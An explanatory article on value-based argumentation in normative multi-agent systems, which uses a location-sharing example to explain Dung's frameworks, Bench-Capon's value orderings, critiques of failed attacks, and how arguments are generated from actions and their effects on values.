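# Value-based argumentation for modelling and inferring value preferences in normative multi-agent systems

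## What are values, norms and arguments in a multi-agent system?

Value-based argumentation is a method in artificial intelligence for representing decisions on which people's values differ. A modeller sets out the arguments for and against an action, labels each one with the value it promotes, such as privacy or pleasure, and uses a person's ranking of those values to determine which arguments that person should accept. The method suits software that acts for people under social rules, because such software needs information about which values its users put first. A program can also do the reverse, called value inference, by estimating a person's ranking from the arguments they accept or from what they do.

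A related line of research addresses the same concern numerically. In *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) describe agents that weigh the values of everyone an action affects and look for a choice that is fair to all of them. Both lines of research draw on a few ideas from computer science and psychology.

### Agents and the people behind them

An agent is a program that acts without a human directing each step. It responds to its surroundings, takes the initiative and interacts with other agents. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2007) take this definition from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. A multi-agent system consists of several such programs interacting.

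The agents relevant here act for a person or organisation, which *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) calls the agent's principal. In the paper, a sociotechnical system consists of the principals, their agents, and the data and devices the agents use. Other people can also have a stake in the system. For example, when an agent decides whether a phone should ring aloud, it affects the caller, the phone's owner, and the library where the owner is sitting.

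In a normative multi-agent system, norms govern how agents interact. A norm is a social expectation about behaviour, and an agent can break it. *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008) quotes an early workshop definition in which agents "can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms". A password prompt is therefore not a norm, because an agent without the password cannot choose to get past it.

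Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* illustrates the practical side of this distinction with a network of scientists who share ocean instruments and data. The network's software can refuse access to a dataset, but it cannot stop a scientist who already has the data from posting it on an outside website. The network can only prohibit such conduct and set a penalty for it.

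### Frank in Times Square

Ajmeri and colleagues illustrate their work with a story about a location-sharing app. Frank, a high school student, enjoys using the app to stay in touch with friends and family. He has promised his mother, Grace, to tell her where he is whenever he is away from home. While visiting Times Square in New York, he meets his uncle Harold, who values his privacy and forbids Frank to share Harold's location publicly. Because they are together, a public post of Frank's location that says who he is with also reveals Harold's location.

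The story contains two norms. Frank has a commitment to Grace, and Harold has placed him under a prohibition. Singh writes every norm in the same form, which Ajmeri and colleagues adopt. The norm binds the subject, who owes it to the object. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is what the subject must or must not bring about.

| | Commitment | Prohibition |
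|---|---|---|
| Subject | Frank | Frank |
| Object | Grace | Harold |
| Condition (antecedent) | Frank is away from home | none stated, so it always applies |
| Consequence (consequent) | Frank shares his location with Grace | Frank shares Harold's location publicly |
| Violation | the condition holds and the consequence does not come about | the condition holds and the consequence comes about |

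Singh's form has a fifth part, the organisation within which the norm arises. He calls this the "context", but elsewhere in this literature that word means an agent's situation, including the place, the people present and the activity. He also describes other types of norm, such as authorisations, which Ajmeri and colleagues omit for simplicity.

With the norms in this form, a program can check any action against them. A public post from Times Square satisfies the commitment, because Grace can read it like everyone else, but violates the prohibition. Silence violates the commitment but satisfies the prohibition. A message to Grace alone satisfies both, which is what the app sends in the original story.

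A sanction is a reward or penalty that follows when an agent satisfies or violates a norm. Harold's annoyance and Grace's thanks would both be sanctions. Singh uses the word only for punishments, and treats a sanction as a norm whose condition can be the violation of another norm. For example, if a member shares data outside the network, the network may expel that member. The penalty need not be automatic. In one of his scenarios, a researcher breaks an agreement by telling the press about a severe algae bloom hidden below the surface of a bay, and the network absolves her because she had to break it to protect public health.

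### Values and value preferences

A value is a broad motive by which people judge actions. An action promotes the values it advances and demotes the values it sets back. For example, posting from Times Square promotes Frank's pleasure and demotes Harold's privacy.

Computer scientists took the idea of values from psychology, mainly from Milton Rokeach and Shalom Schwartz. According to Steinert's *Psychology and Value* (2023), Rokeach thought of values as lasting beliefs that one way of behaving, or one end state of life, is preferable to its opposite. He listed 18 terminal values, which are the end states people want, and 18 instrumental values, which are ways of behaving such as politeness and courage. He held that everyone has all 36 values but that people rank them differently. The terminal values in the University of Delaware's *Instrumental and Terminal Values Worksheet* (2017) include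 pleasure, family security and social recognition.

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. His shorter list has ten values, distinguished by the goal each expresses: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Some pairs tend to conflict. Pursuing personal success (achievement), for example, often gets in the way of helping others (benevolence). To test whether the list was complete, researchers in 18 countries added items they thought it missed for their own culture, and no further basic value emerged from the analysis. Schwartz counts this as supporting evidence but says no definitive test exists.

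Schwartz's list includes security, and pleasure falls under his value of hedonism. Privacy is on neither man's list, but Ajmeri and colleagues treat it as a value alongside pleasure, recognition and security because people who share their location care about it. This is normal practice, and it is mostly harmless because the formal methods work with whatever list the modeller supplies. But the evidence that Schwartz's ten values are universal does not apply to a list made for a phone app.

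A value preference is the greater importance that an agent gives to one value than to another. An agent's value preferences together make up its value ordering. Rokeach assumed that a person can rank any value above or below any other, whereas Schwartz allows ties. This difference matters when a program has to store the ordering. Ajmeri and colleagues also allow ties, but they rule out cycles, such as preferring pleasure to privacy, privacy to security, and security to pleasure.

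They also tie every preference to a context, writing

(*v* ≻ *w*, *c*)

for "the user prefers value *v* to value *w* in context *c*". When Frank travels to Yale for a mathematics olympiad, his agent stores (pleasure ≻ privacy, olympiad) and (recognition ≻ privacy, olympiad). Neither entry settles what he would want at a hospital.

Murukannaiah and colleagues give an example in which context affects what an agent does. Charlie, who is visually impaired, prefers safety to privacy when he travels, so his agent photographs his surroundings and sends the pictures to his friends. When he travels with Dave, a friend he trusts, the agent has no reason to give up any of Charlie's privacy.

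This is slightly at odds with Schwartz's claim that values hold across situations. Steinert's account of Schwartz partly reconciles the two. A value stays important to a person wherever it is at stake, but its weight depends on how relevant it is to the situation. On that reading, Charlie still values safety as much as before, but it is less relevant to his choice because Dave's company has taken care of it.

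### Why norms and values pull apart

*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes values as intrinsic motivators and norms as extrinsic ones. Norms express what others expect of a person, usually through an organisation's laws, guidelines or contracts. Values and norms can favour different actions. For example, a vaccination mandate conflicts with the values of someone who opposes vaccination on religious grounds. A strict mask rule can stay in force while most passengers ignore it, and a rule made for a pandemic can remain after the pandemic ends.

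One set of norms has to serve people who rank their values differently, so it will fit some of them badly. People may also not know their own ranking until they have to act on it. Even a good fit may not last, because members come and go and both norms and values change. The norms conflict mildly with Frank's values. Harold's prohibition rules out the post that would give Frank the most pleasure, and keeping his promise to Grace means giving up some of his own privacy.

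Outer and inner motives are less distinct than these labels suggest. Conformity, one of Schwartz's ten values, means restraining impulses that would upset others or violate social expectations, so a person who ranks it high has an inner reason to follow norms in general. Boella and colleagues similarly contrast two views of normative systems. On the legalistic view, agents often comply because of sanctions. On the interactionist view, a norm can emerge without any enforcement because the agents' goals coincide or they share the same values.

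This matters for value inference because if Frank posts nothing, his silence looks the same whether he cares about Harold's privacy or only wants to avoid a quarrel. Ajmeri and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems because existing measures of compliance do not separate people who have made a norm their own from people who fear the penalty.

### Arguments, attacks and defence

The standard theory of how arguments fare against one another comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, deliberately ignores what arguments say. His argumentation framework is a pair (*AR*, *attacks*), where *AR* is a set of arguments and *attacks* records which argument counts against which. On a diagram the arguments are dots and the attacks are arrows. Everything else follows from a few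 definitions:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself.
- An argument is acceptable with respect to a set *S* if, whenever some argument attacks it, a member of *S* attacks that attacker. In other words, *S* defends it.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that cannot grow any further and stay admissible.

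A preferred extension is thus a largest position that a reasonable person could hold against all objections on the table.

Frank's dilemma gives a small framework to try this on. Suppose that the only choice is whether to post publicly or not at all, which leaves out the convenient message to Grace. Three arguments bear on it, each of which promotes a different value:

- **A** (pleasure): Frank should post his location publicly, because he enjoys sharing it.
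- **B** (privacy): Frank should not post, because the post reveals where Harold is.
- **C** (security): Hiding the location would leave the family unable to find Frank if he got into trouble.

B attacks A, C attacks B, and nothing attacks C. The norms do not appear among the arguments, but B is the reason behind Harold's prohibition, and C is a plausible reason for the promise to Grace.

With only A and B, B attacks A and nothing attacks B, so the only preferred extension is {B} and Frank stays silent. When C is added, {B} is no longer admissible, because C attacks B and nothing attacks C. {A} is not admissible either, because A does not attack B. But {A, C} is admissible, because it is conflict-free and C attacks B, the only argument that attacks A. No larger set is conflict-free, so {A, C} is the only preferred extension, and Frank posts.

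C makes A acceptable again, even though C contains no reason in favour of pleasure. Researchers call this reinstatement, where a defeated argument becomes acceptable again because an accepted argument attacks its attacker.

A arguably attacks B as well, since Frank cannot both post and not post. Adding this attack does not change the result, and it produces the same pattern as Dung's opening example, where he quotes the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In that example, two people from countries at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. One complains that the other's government does not recognise theirs, and the other replies that the failure is mutual. The first then calls the other's government terrorist, which would justify not recognising it. The first speaker's two arguments form the only preferred extension.

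When arguments attack each other, a framework can have more than one preferred extension. In Dung's example, one argument says that Richard Nixon was presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican, and another that he presumably was because he was a Quaker. Each argument defends itself by attacking the other, so each forms a preferred extension alone. Dung proves that every framework has at least one preferred extension, though it may be empty, for example when the only argument attacks itself.

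In all these cases, every attack succeeds. C overcomes B regardless of what Frank, Grace and Harold care about, even though they care about different things. A value-based argumentation framework (VAF) keeps Dung's attack relation, labels each argument with its value, and uses one agent's value ordering to decide which attacks succeed as defeats.

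## How does an ordering of values decide which arguments an agent accepts?

The Liverpool computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon introduced the VAF in 2002 in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*. His opening example is a dispute about income tax. One person wants to raise it to promote equality, and another objects that society should reward enterprise. The arguments conflict, but neither person is likely to withdraw, because they rank the two values differently. In Dung's theory, the only way to defend an argument is to attack its attacker. Bench-Capon also lets a person defend an argument by ranking its value above the attacker's.

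The idea comes from the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman. Bench-Capon and Dunne, in *Value Based Argumentation Frameworks*, quote his remark that people who oppose each other over a decision need not have made an error of logic or calculation. In court, both sides may have sound arguments, and the judge decides by preferring one to the other. Perelman held that an argument's strength depends on its audience, which is why the literature calls a value ordering an "audience". The title of the later journal version of the theory, Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), reflects Perelman's view that people argue in such disputes to persuade rather than to prove.

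### When an attack becomes a defeat

Bench-Capon defines a VAF as a list of five things, ⟨*AR*, *attacks*, *V*, *val*, *valpref*⟩:

- *AR* and *attacks* are the arguments and attacks of Dung's theory.
- *V* is a non-empty set of values.
- *val* labels each argument with the one value in *V* that accepting it would promote or defend. (Later work allows several.)
- *valpref* contains an agent's value preferences, as pairs of values with the preferred value first.

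The preferences must be consistent. An agent that prefers pleasure to privacy and privacy to security must also prefer pleasure to security. It cannot prefer a value to itself, or prefer each of two values to the other. These conditions rule out the same cycles that Ajmeri and colleagues exclude, without requiring a preference between every pair of values.

The ordering affects the arguments through a single rule:

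*A* defeats *B* if and only if *A* attacks *B* and the agent does not prefer *val*(*B*) to *val*(*A*).

An attack therefore fails only when the agent strictly prefers the attacked argument's value. It succeeds if both arguments promote the same value or the agent has no preference between their values. Suppose Frank's agent has stored only one preference, pleasure over privacy. B (privacy) attacks A (pleasure), but the attack fails. C (security) attacks B, and the attack succeeds because the agent has no preference between security and privacy. The agent accepts A and C, so Frank posts.

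Dung's other definitions still apply, with defeats in place of attacks, so a set of arguments is conflict-free if every attack between its members fails. To apply these definitions in practice, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, delete every failed attack from the diagram and treat what is left as an ordinary Dung framework. They also let one VAF include many possible value orderings, so Frank, Grace and Harold can share a diagram and disagree only about which attacks to delete.

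If all the arguments in a VAF promote the same value, every attack succeeds and the VAF is the same as Dung's framework. If each argument has its own value, ranking the values amounts to ranking the arguments. Leila Amgoud and Claudette Cayrol had already proposed preference-based frameworks, which rank arguments directly. As Atkinson and Wyner (2013) point out in *The Value of Values*, those frameworks don't specify where the ranking comes from, whereas a VAF derives it from what accepting each argument would promote. Both kinds of framework ignore attacks by weaker arguments on stronger ones, so objections to this apply to both.

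Factual arguments need separate treatment because preferring pleasure is no reason to disbelieve an inconvenient fact. Atkinson and Bench-Capon label such arguments with the value "truth" and require every ordering to put truth first. Suppose a fourth argument, D, is that Harold went home an hour ago, so the post would not reveal where he is. D attacks B and defeats it under every ordering, however much Frank cares about privacy.

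An ordering shows which of two values ranks higher but not by how much, and the framework does not add arguments together. So once Frank ranks privacy above security, no number of arguments that promote security can defeat B.

### Why one ordering gives one answer

Bench-Capon and Dunne prove that a Dung framework has several preferred extensions, as in the Nixon example, only if its attacks form a cycle of even length. If three arguments attack one another in a ring, which is a cycle of odd length, the only preferred extension is empty.

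When an agent ranks all the values, this breaks any cycle of attacks that contains arguments for at least two of them, because somewhere in the cycle an argument for a lower-ranked value must attack one for a higher-ranked value, and that attack fails. The only condition the VAF must meet is therefore that no cycle of attacks lies entirely within a single value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon prove that each ordering then gives exactly one preferred extension, which is never empty.

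A short algorithm finds this extension:

1. Accept every argument that no remaining argument defeats.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument defeats.
3. Remove the accepted and rejected arguments, and repeat with the rest until none remain.

If Frank ranks security above privacy and privacy above pleasure, the algorithm accepts C, rejects B, and accepts A on the second pass. If he ranks privacy first, it accepts B and C together and rejects A. Dunne and Bench-Capon state in *Identifying Audience Preferences in Legal and Social Domains* that the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks. A program can also check the condition quickly by looking for cycles among the arguments for each value in turn.

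Dunne and Bench-Capon do not think the condition is very restrictive, because a cycle within one value suggests that the modeller has formulated the problem badly. Their reasoning is less convincing for an agent whose decisions affect several people. A dispatcher with one ambulance and two patients has two arguments, one for sending it to each patient, which attack each other and both promote life. Neither argument is badly formulated, but no ranking of values can decide between them. Bench-Capon calls an even cycle of this kind a dilemma with no rational grounds for choosing.

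The guarantee also depends on a strict ranking, which Dunne and Bench-Capon assume but Schwartz does not, and neither do Ajmeri and colleagues. Suppose Frank ranks pleasure and privacy equally, both above security, and that A and B attack each other. Both of these attacks succeed, while C's attack on B fails. This gives two preferred extensions, {A, C} and {B, C}, so his agent has no basis for choosing between posting and staying silent.

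### Frank's six possible orderings

Three values can be ranked strictly in six ways. In the table below, S stands for security, P for privacy and L for pleasure. The only attacks are B on A and C on B.

| Value ordering | Does B defeat A? | Does C defeat B? | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| S ≻ P ≻ L | yes | yes | {A, C} |
| S ≻ L ≻ P | no | yes | {A, C} |
| L ≻ S ≻ P | no | yes | {A, C} |
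| P ≻ S ≻ L | yes | no | {B, C} |
| P ≻ L ≻ S | yes | no | {B, C} |
| L ≻ P ≻ S | no | no | {A, B, C} |

Frank posts whenever he ranks security above privacy. Under S ≻ P ≻ L he posts even though he cares least about pleasure, because C defeats B, which reinstates A. This is slightly odd, since his reason for posting is security but the accepted argument that recommends posting is about pleasure. C counts only as an objection to B because the modeller entered it that way.

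When Frank puts privacy first, he stays silent but still accepts C. He grants that his family might be unable to find him but thinks Harold's privacy matters more.

The relative rank of security and pleasure never changes the result by itself, because no attack connects A and C. An observer who knew only that Frank accepted A and C therefore could not tell which of the two values he ranked higher.

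Under L ≻ P ≻ S, both attacks fail, so Frank accepts every argument, including the one for posting and the one against it. Critics of the VAF object to such results.

### Arguments that every ordering accepts

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it is in the preferred extension under every ordering, subjectively acceptable if it is there under at least one, and indefensible if it is there under none. In Frank's case, C is objectively acceptable. A and B are only subjectively acceptable, since A is in the preferred extension under four orderings and B under three.

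C passes the test because nothing attacks it. If the agent learns that Harold has gone home (argument D), D defeats B under every ordering, so A becomes objectively acceptable and B indefensible. People who rank privacy and pleasure differently should then still agree that Frank may post.

Bench-Capon's main result is that an argument can be objectively acceptable even when its attackers are not factual. The smallest example is a ring of three arguments, in which X attacks Y, Y attacks Z, and Z attacks X. X and Y promote one value and Z promotes another. If Z's value ranks higher, Y's attack on Z fails and the agent accepts Z. If Z's value ranks lower, Z's attack on X fails and the agent accepts X. X then defeats Y, the only attacker of Z, so the agent accepts Z under this ordering too.

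Bench-Capon applies this to a standard puzzle from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of another diabetic, Carla, and takes some of her insulin to save his life. The puzzle is whether he must compensate her. Bench-Capon's diagram has six arguments, of which four promote life and two promote property. The argument for compensation promotes property. Its only attacker is the argument that Hal is too poor to pay, which promotes life because nobody should die for being poor.

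Hal owes compensation whether life or property ranks higher. If property ranks higher, his plea of poverty fails. If life ranks higher, the plea can defeat the argument for compensation, but the plea is itself defeated. Hal has endangered Carla, who may need the insulin herself, and this defeats the claim that a person may do anything to stay alive. With that claim defeated, the agent accepts the principle that nobody may save their own life by endangering someone else's, which defeats the plea of poverty.

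The result depends on which arguments the modeller includes. When Bench-Capon changes the story so that Carla is a pharmacist who does not need insulin, the argument that Hal has endangered her disappears, and whether he must compensate her depends on the ordering of values. An argument is therefore "objectively acceptable" only relative to a particular diagram, meaning that it is acceptable there under every ordering of the values. Adding a new argument can remove that status, and Bench-Capon works out where a person who dislikes a conclusion should add one.

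### How hard it is to check every ordering

Computing which arguments an agent accepts is fast when its value ordering is known, but it is harder to determine whether an argument is accepted under some ordering or under all of them. *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems* (Dunne and Bench-Capon, 2004) shows that deciding whether an argument is subjectively acceptable, meaning accepted under at least one ordering, is NP-complete. The fast algorithm above can check whether a given ordering leads to acceptance, but no known method finds such an ordering efficiently in every case. Deciding whether an argument is objectively acceptable, meaning accepted under every ordering, is coNP-complete. A negative answer is easy to check, because a single ordering under which the argument is rejected proves that it is not objectively acceptable.

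The difficulty comes from the number of orderings. Schwartz's ten values have 3,628,800 strict rankings, which a computer could try one by one on a small diagram. Rokeach's 18 terminal values have about 6.4 quadrillion. Dunne notes in *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation* that the problems remain hard to solve efficiently even under very severe limits on the structure of the attacks. However, he found a large class of frameworks with efficient solutions by looking at which values conflict with each other.

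Ordyniak, Szeider and Kim (2011) describe this intractability as an important limitation on real-world use, though how much it matters depends on the application. An agent that already knows Frank's ordering never has to solve either problem, while a designer who wants a decision that all users could accept, whatever their values, has to solve the harder kind of problem.

### Accepting both "post" and "do not post"

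Under L ≻ P ≻ S, Frank accepts both an argument that he should post and an argument that he should not. The attack between them fails, and because a failed attack has no further effect, nothing in the framework records that the two arguments are incompatible.

Leila Amgoud and Srdjan Vesic raised this objection against Bench-Capon's framework and two related ones. In their example from *Repairing Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, an expert argues that a violin is expensive because Stradivari made it, and a three-year-old says that Stradivari did not make it. The child's argument attacks the expert's, but the attack fails because the expert's argument is stronger. Both arguments end up in the same extension, so the agent concludes both that Stradivari made the violin and that he did not.

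The example is not an entirely fair criticism of the VAF. Amgoud and Vesic give the arguments the values "expert" and "child", which describe how reliable the speakers are, not what accepting the arguments would promote. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would assign both arguments the value of truth. The child's attack would then succeed, and the agent would believe the child. This result is also bad, but it shows only that a value ordering is unsuitable for judging reliability. Frank's case supports the objection better because pleasure and privacy are genuine values.

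Amgoud and Vesic (2014), in *Rich preference-based argumentation frameworks*, add that this mistake can lead to others. Suppose someone argues that the violin is solid because Stradivari made it, and the child replies that it is uninteresting because it is not solid. The first argument attacks the child's reply, but the child's denial that Stradivari made the violin attacks the first argument and so defends the reply. An agent that wrongly accepts the denial therefore also accepts that the violin is uninteresting.

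Bench-Capon answers part of this in his original paper. In the income tax dispute, he says, each person may accept both arguments. Someone who favours equality can agree that it is right to reward enterprise, "but not at the expense of equality". Nofal, Dunne and Atkinson, in *Towards Average-Case Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation*, treat it as normal that a person accepts both arguments when one attacks the other and the person prefers the attacked argument's value. On this reading, Frank accepts B in the sense that he agrees Harold's privacy is a good reason not to post, although pleasure outweighs it.

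That describes people well, but Frank's agent also has to decide whether to post, and it can't do so from a list of good reasons on both sides alone. It could follow the accepted argument with the highest-ranked value, which here is A. This extra rule is not part of the VAF, and it still lets an outweighed argument, such as the child's denial, defend others.

### Reversing failed attacks

Amgoud and Vesic (2014) propose reversing a failed attack instead of deleting it. If B attacks A but the agent prefers A, then A defeats B, so the agent can no longer accept both. Amgoud and Vesic prove that no extension contains two conflicting arguments. *ABA+* (2016), a formalism for reasoning from assumptions, also reverses failed attacks, although most approaches discard them.

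Reversal keeps the VAF's guarantee of a single set of accepted arguments. Under a strict ranking of values, every attack between arguments with different values runs from the higher-ranked value to the lower, so a cycle could form only among arguments that share a value, and the VAF already forbids such cycles.

For L ≻ P ≻ S, reversal removes the contradiction. Both attacks are reversed, so A defeats B and B attacks C. The agent accepts A, rejects B, and accepts C because A defends it, so Frank posts.

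Under P ≻ S ≻ L, however, C's failed attack on B is reversed, so B defeats C. B still defeats A, so the agent accepts only B. The same happens under P ≻ L ≻ S. C is no longer objectively acceptable, although nobody has argued against it. Frank can reasonably decide that Harold's privacy matters more than letting his family find him. But rejecting C amounts to denying that silence would leave them unable to find him, and he has no reason to deny that.

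Reversing a failed attack gives a stranger result in Hal's case. In Bench-Capon's diagram, the argument for compensation attacks the argument that Hal has endangered Carla, because replacing the insulin would remove the danger. This attack fails if life ranks above property. If the attack is then reversed, the argument that Hal has endangered Carla defeats the argument for compensating her. The conclusion that Hal owes compensation under both orderings no longer holds, because he put her life at risk.

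*Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, by Kaci, van der Torre and Villata, makes a similar criticism with a family example. A parent forbids a child to watch television on a weekday evening because the child has classes. The child replies that the classes have been cancelled. Even if the parent's argument is preferred, reversing the attack should not let it defeat the child's. The parent needs a new argument to keep the ban.

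### Other ways to treat a failed attack

Kaci and colleagues compare deletion and reversal with two further rules. Under the first, a one-way attack always succeeds, and preferences matter only when two arguments attack each other. The second turns a failed one-way attack into a mutual one. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) instead uses defeats to decide whether a set of arguments can defend itself, and the original attacks to decide whether the set is free of conflict.

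The next table applies these rules to Frank's three arguments. "Or" separates alternative preferred extensions. The last row uses deletion again but adds A's attack on B.

| Treatment of failed attacks | Security above privacy (three orderings) | Privacy first (two orderings) | L ≻ P ≻ S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | {A, C} | {B, C} | {A, B, C} |
| Reverse them | {A, C} | {B} | {A, C} |
| Let one-way attacks succeed anyway | {A, C} | {A, C} | {A, C} |
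| Make them mutual | {A, C} | {A, C} or {B} | {A, C} or {B} |
| Use attacks to test for conflict | {A, C} | {B} or {C} | {A, C} or {B} |
| Delete them, with A and B attacking each other | {A, C} | {B, C} | {A, C} |

If one-way attacks always succeed, Frank's ordering has no effect. He posts even when he puts privacy first, which defeats the purpose of recording his values. Making failed attacks mutual avoids contradictions but leaves his agent undecided whenever he ranks privacy above security. Using attacks to test for conflict has the same drawback, and under the two orderings with privacy first, one of the extensions contains only C, with no argument for or against posting.

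Kaci and colleagues see an advantage in letting one-way attacks succeed. When an agent learns a user's preferences one question at a time, they want its set of accepted arguments to grow without losing any. They claim that deletion also has this property if the agent uses the grounded extension, the most cautious of Dung's alternatives, but Frank's case is a counterexample. With no preferences stored, his agent accepts A and C. When it learns that he prefers privacy to security, it drops A and accepts B and C. It is also doubtful that the agent should keep every accepted argument here, because Frank's answer is a good reason to change the decision.

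The last row of the table gives the best results for Frank. He posts under four orderings and stays silent under two, never accepts both A and B, and always accepts C. The approach in this row needs no new theory. The contradiction arose because the diagram showed B as an objection to A but not A as an objection to B, even though posting and not posting exclude each other. Amgoud and Vesic (2014) prove that deletion and reversal give the same extensions when every attack is mutual.

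C's attack on B can safely remain one-way because the two arguments do not exclude each other. Frank can recognise the risk to his safety and still protect Harold's privacy. A modeller should therefore use mutual attacks between arguments for incompatible actions, and one-way attacks where one argument only weighs against another.

This remedy does not always work. Amgoud and Vesic (2014) point out that making all attacks mutual can lead a program to accept inconsistent conclusions if it builds its arguments from a set of logical formulas. They propose reversing attacks instead. Researchers have not agreed on a general answer, and *The Effect of Preferences in Abstract Argumentation under a Claim-Centric View* advises care in choosing how to handle preferences. When the choice is between actions, though, the modeller usually knows which ones exclude each other and can draw the attacks accordingly.

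## How are arguments built from actions and their effects on values?

In the Times Square example, a modeller wrote the arguments, chose a value for each one and drew the attacks by hand. An agent that faces many such decisions needs a way to produce the arguments itself. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, provide a template for this, building on the work of the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton. An argument for an action states:

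1. the current circumstances
2. the action
3. the new circumstances that the action would bring about
4. the goal that would then hold
5. the value that reaching this goal would promote

For example, Frank is in Times Square with Harold and should send Grace a message. She would then know where he is and whom he is with. The goal is only that she knows where he is, which promotes the value of security by making Frank safer. A negative version of the template gives arguments against an action on the grounds that its result would demote a value.

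These arguments are presumptive, meaning they hold until someone raises a successful objection. *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007) lists 17 standard objections, called critical questions, and sorts them into three stages of reasoning.

| Stage | What people can dispute | Examples for Frank's message to Grace |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation (8 questions) | what an action leads to, which values it promotes, what counts as a value | Does Grace's knowing where he is make Frank safer? |
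| Epistemic reasoning (2 questions) | the current facts and what other people will do | Is Harold still there? Will Grace read the message? |
| Action selection (7 questions) | alternatives and side effects | Could Frank stay safe some other way? Does the message demote Harold's privacy? |

Only the last stage depends on the value ordering.

### From labelled moves to arguments

To generate arguments, an agent needs a model of what its actions do. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a transition system, a set of possible states of the world and the moves between them. For every move and every value, a label shows whether the move promotes the value (+), demotes it (−) or leaves it unchanged (=). Each + gives an argument for an action, and each − gives an argument against one.

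In the original version, the labels depend only on the states before and after the move. *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2017) also lets them depend on the action itself. For example, Tom and Dick end up with fish whichever of them does the fishing, but if Tom enjoys fishing and Dick does not, only Tom's fishing promotes pleasure. The original arguments also cover only the next state. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Taking the Long View* removes this limit.

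In *Engineering Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Singh tells the Times Square story with an aunt, Hope, in Harold's place. He gives Frank three options and names one value that each promotes: pleasure for Frank if he shares his location with everyone, safety for Grace if he shares it only with her, and privacy for Hope if he shares it with nobody. The table below includes Harold again and adds the values that each option demotes.

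| Action | Pleasure | Security | Harold's privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with all | + | = | − |
| Share with Grace only | = | + | = |
| Share with nobody | = | − | + |

A public post is marked = for security because it lets Frank's family, but also strangers, find him. The message to Grace is marked = for privacy because Harold objects only to public sharing.

Black and Atkinson, in *Choosing persuasive arguments for action*, write each argument as an action, a goal, a value and a sign. The table has five labels other than =, so it gives five arguments:

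- **for sharing with all**, because it promotes pleasure
- **against sharing with all**, because it demotes privacy
- **for sharing with Grace only**, because it promotes security
- **for sharing with nobody**, because it promotes privacy
- **against sharing with nobody**, because it demotes security

The agent considers only actions that achieve its goal, so the goal has to be one that all three actions achieve, such as settling who can see Frank's location. If the goal were to stay in touch with friends and family, sharing with nobody would not achieve it, and the agent would have no arguments about that option.

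### Black and Atkinson's rules for attacks

Black and Atkinson turn five of the critical questions about action selection into rules for drawing attacks. Two arguments that concern the same goal conflict under three conditions:

1. An argument against an action attacks every argument for that action.
2. Two arguments for the same action attack each other if they promote different values.
3. Two arguments for different actions attack each other.

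Attacks under the first condition are one-way, and the others are mutual. The same pattern gave the best results for Frank's original three arguments, but a program now draws the attacks.

Under the second condition, two arguments can attack each other even though they recommend the same action. If a public post also promotes recognition, as Ajmeri and colleagues assume, the arguments for posting based on pleasure and on recognition attack each other. The condition comes from the question of whether an action promotes some other value, which challenges the reason for the action rather than the action itself. An agent that ranks pleasure above recognition therefore posts for pleasure alone.

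For one-way attacks, Black and Atkinson keep the VAF's rule that an attack fails only if the agent prefers the attacked argument's value. For mutual attacks, they require the agent to prefer the attacker's value for the attack to succeed. They also require a strict ranking of all the values. Under these rules, the agent discards any action that promotes no value, or that demotes a value at least as important as the highest-ranked value it promotes. From the rest, it chooses the action that promotes the highest-ranked value. Frank therefore shares with everyone if he ranks pleasure first, with Grace if he ranks security first, and with nobody if he ranks privacy first.

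If Frank ranks pleasure above privacy, he still accepts the privacy argument against posting, since nothing attacks it. This no longer prevents his agent from deciding, because Black and Atkinson count an action as agreeable if the agent accepts at least one argument for it.

Black and Atkinson's stricter rule matters when two actions promote the same value. In a VAF both attacks would succeed, giving two preferred extensions. Under their rule neither succeeds, so both actions are agreeable. That suits the dispatcher with one ambulance and two patients, who may send it to either. It works less well when one action is clearly better. For example, a modeller who forgets about strangers might label the public post + for security. If Frank ranks security first, he then finds the post and the message to Grace equally agreeable, although only the post exposes Harold. The rules do not use lower-ranked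 values to break the tie.

### Arguments that promote several values

In Black and Atkinson's approach, a public post that promotes both pleasure and recognition gives two arguments, one for each value. *Preference-based argumentation* (Kaci and van der Torre, 2008) instead allows one argument to promote several values, or none.

The VAF's defeat rule then no longer gives a clear answer. If an argument for privacy attacks one that promotes both privacy and pleasure, it is not obvious which values to compare. Kaci and van der Torre treat a value preference as a comparison between two groups of arguments, and "privacy is preferred to pleasure" can then mean that:

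- every privacy argument ranks above every pleasure argument
- the best privacy argument ranks above the best pleasure argument
- the worst privacy argument ranks above the worst pleasure argument

A VAF implicitly uses the strongest reading, in which every argument that promotes privacy ranks above every argument that promotes the other value. This is impossible if one argument promotes both values, because that argument would have to rank above itself. Kaci and van der Torre concentrate on the other two readings because they prove that any preference under the strongest reading can be rewritten as a set of preferences under either of them.

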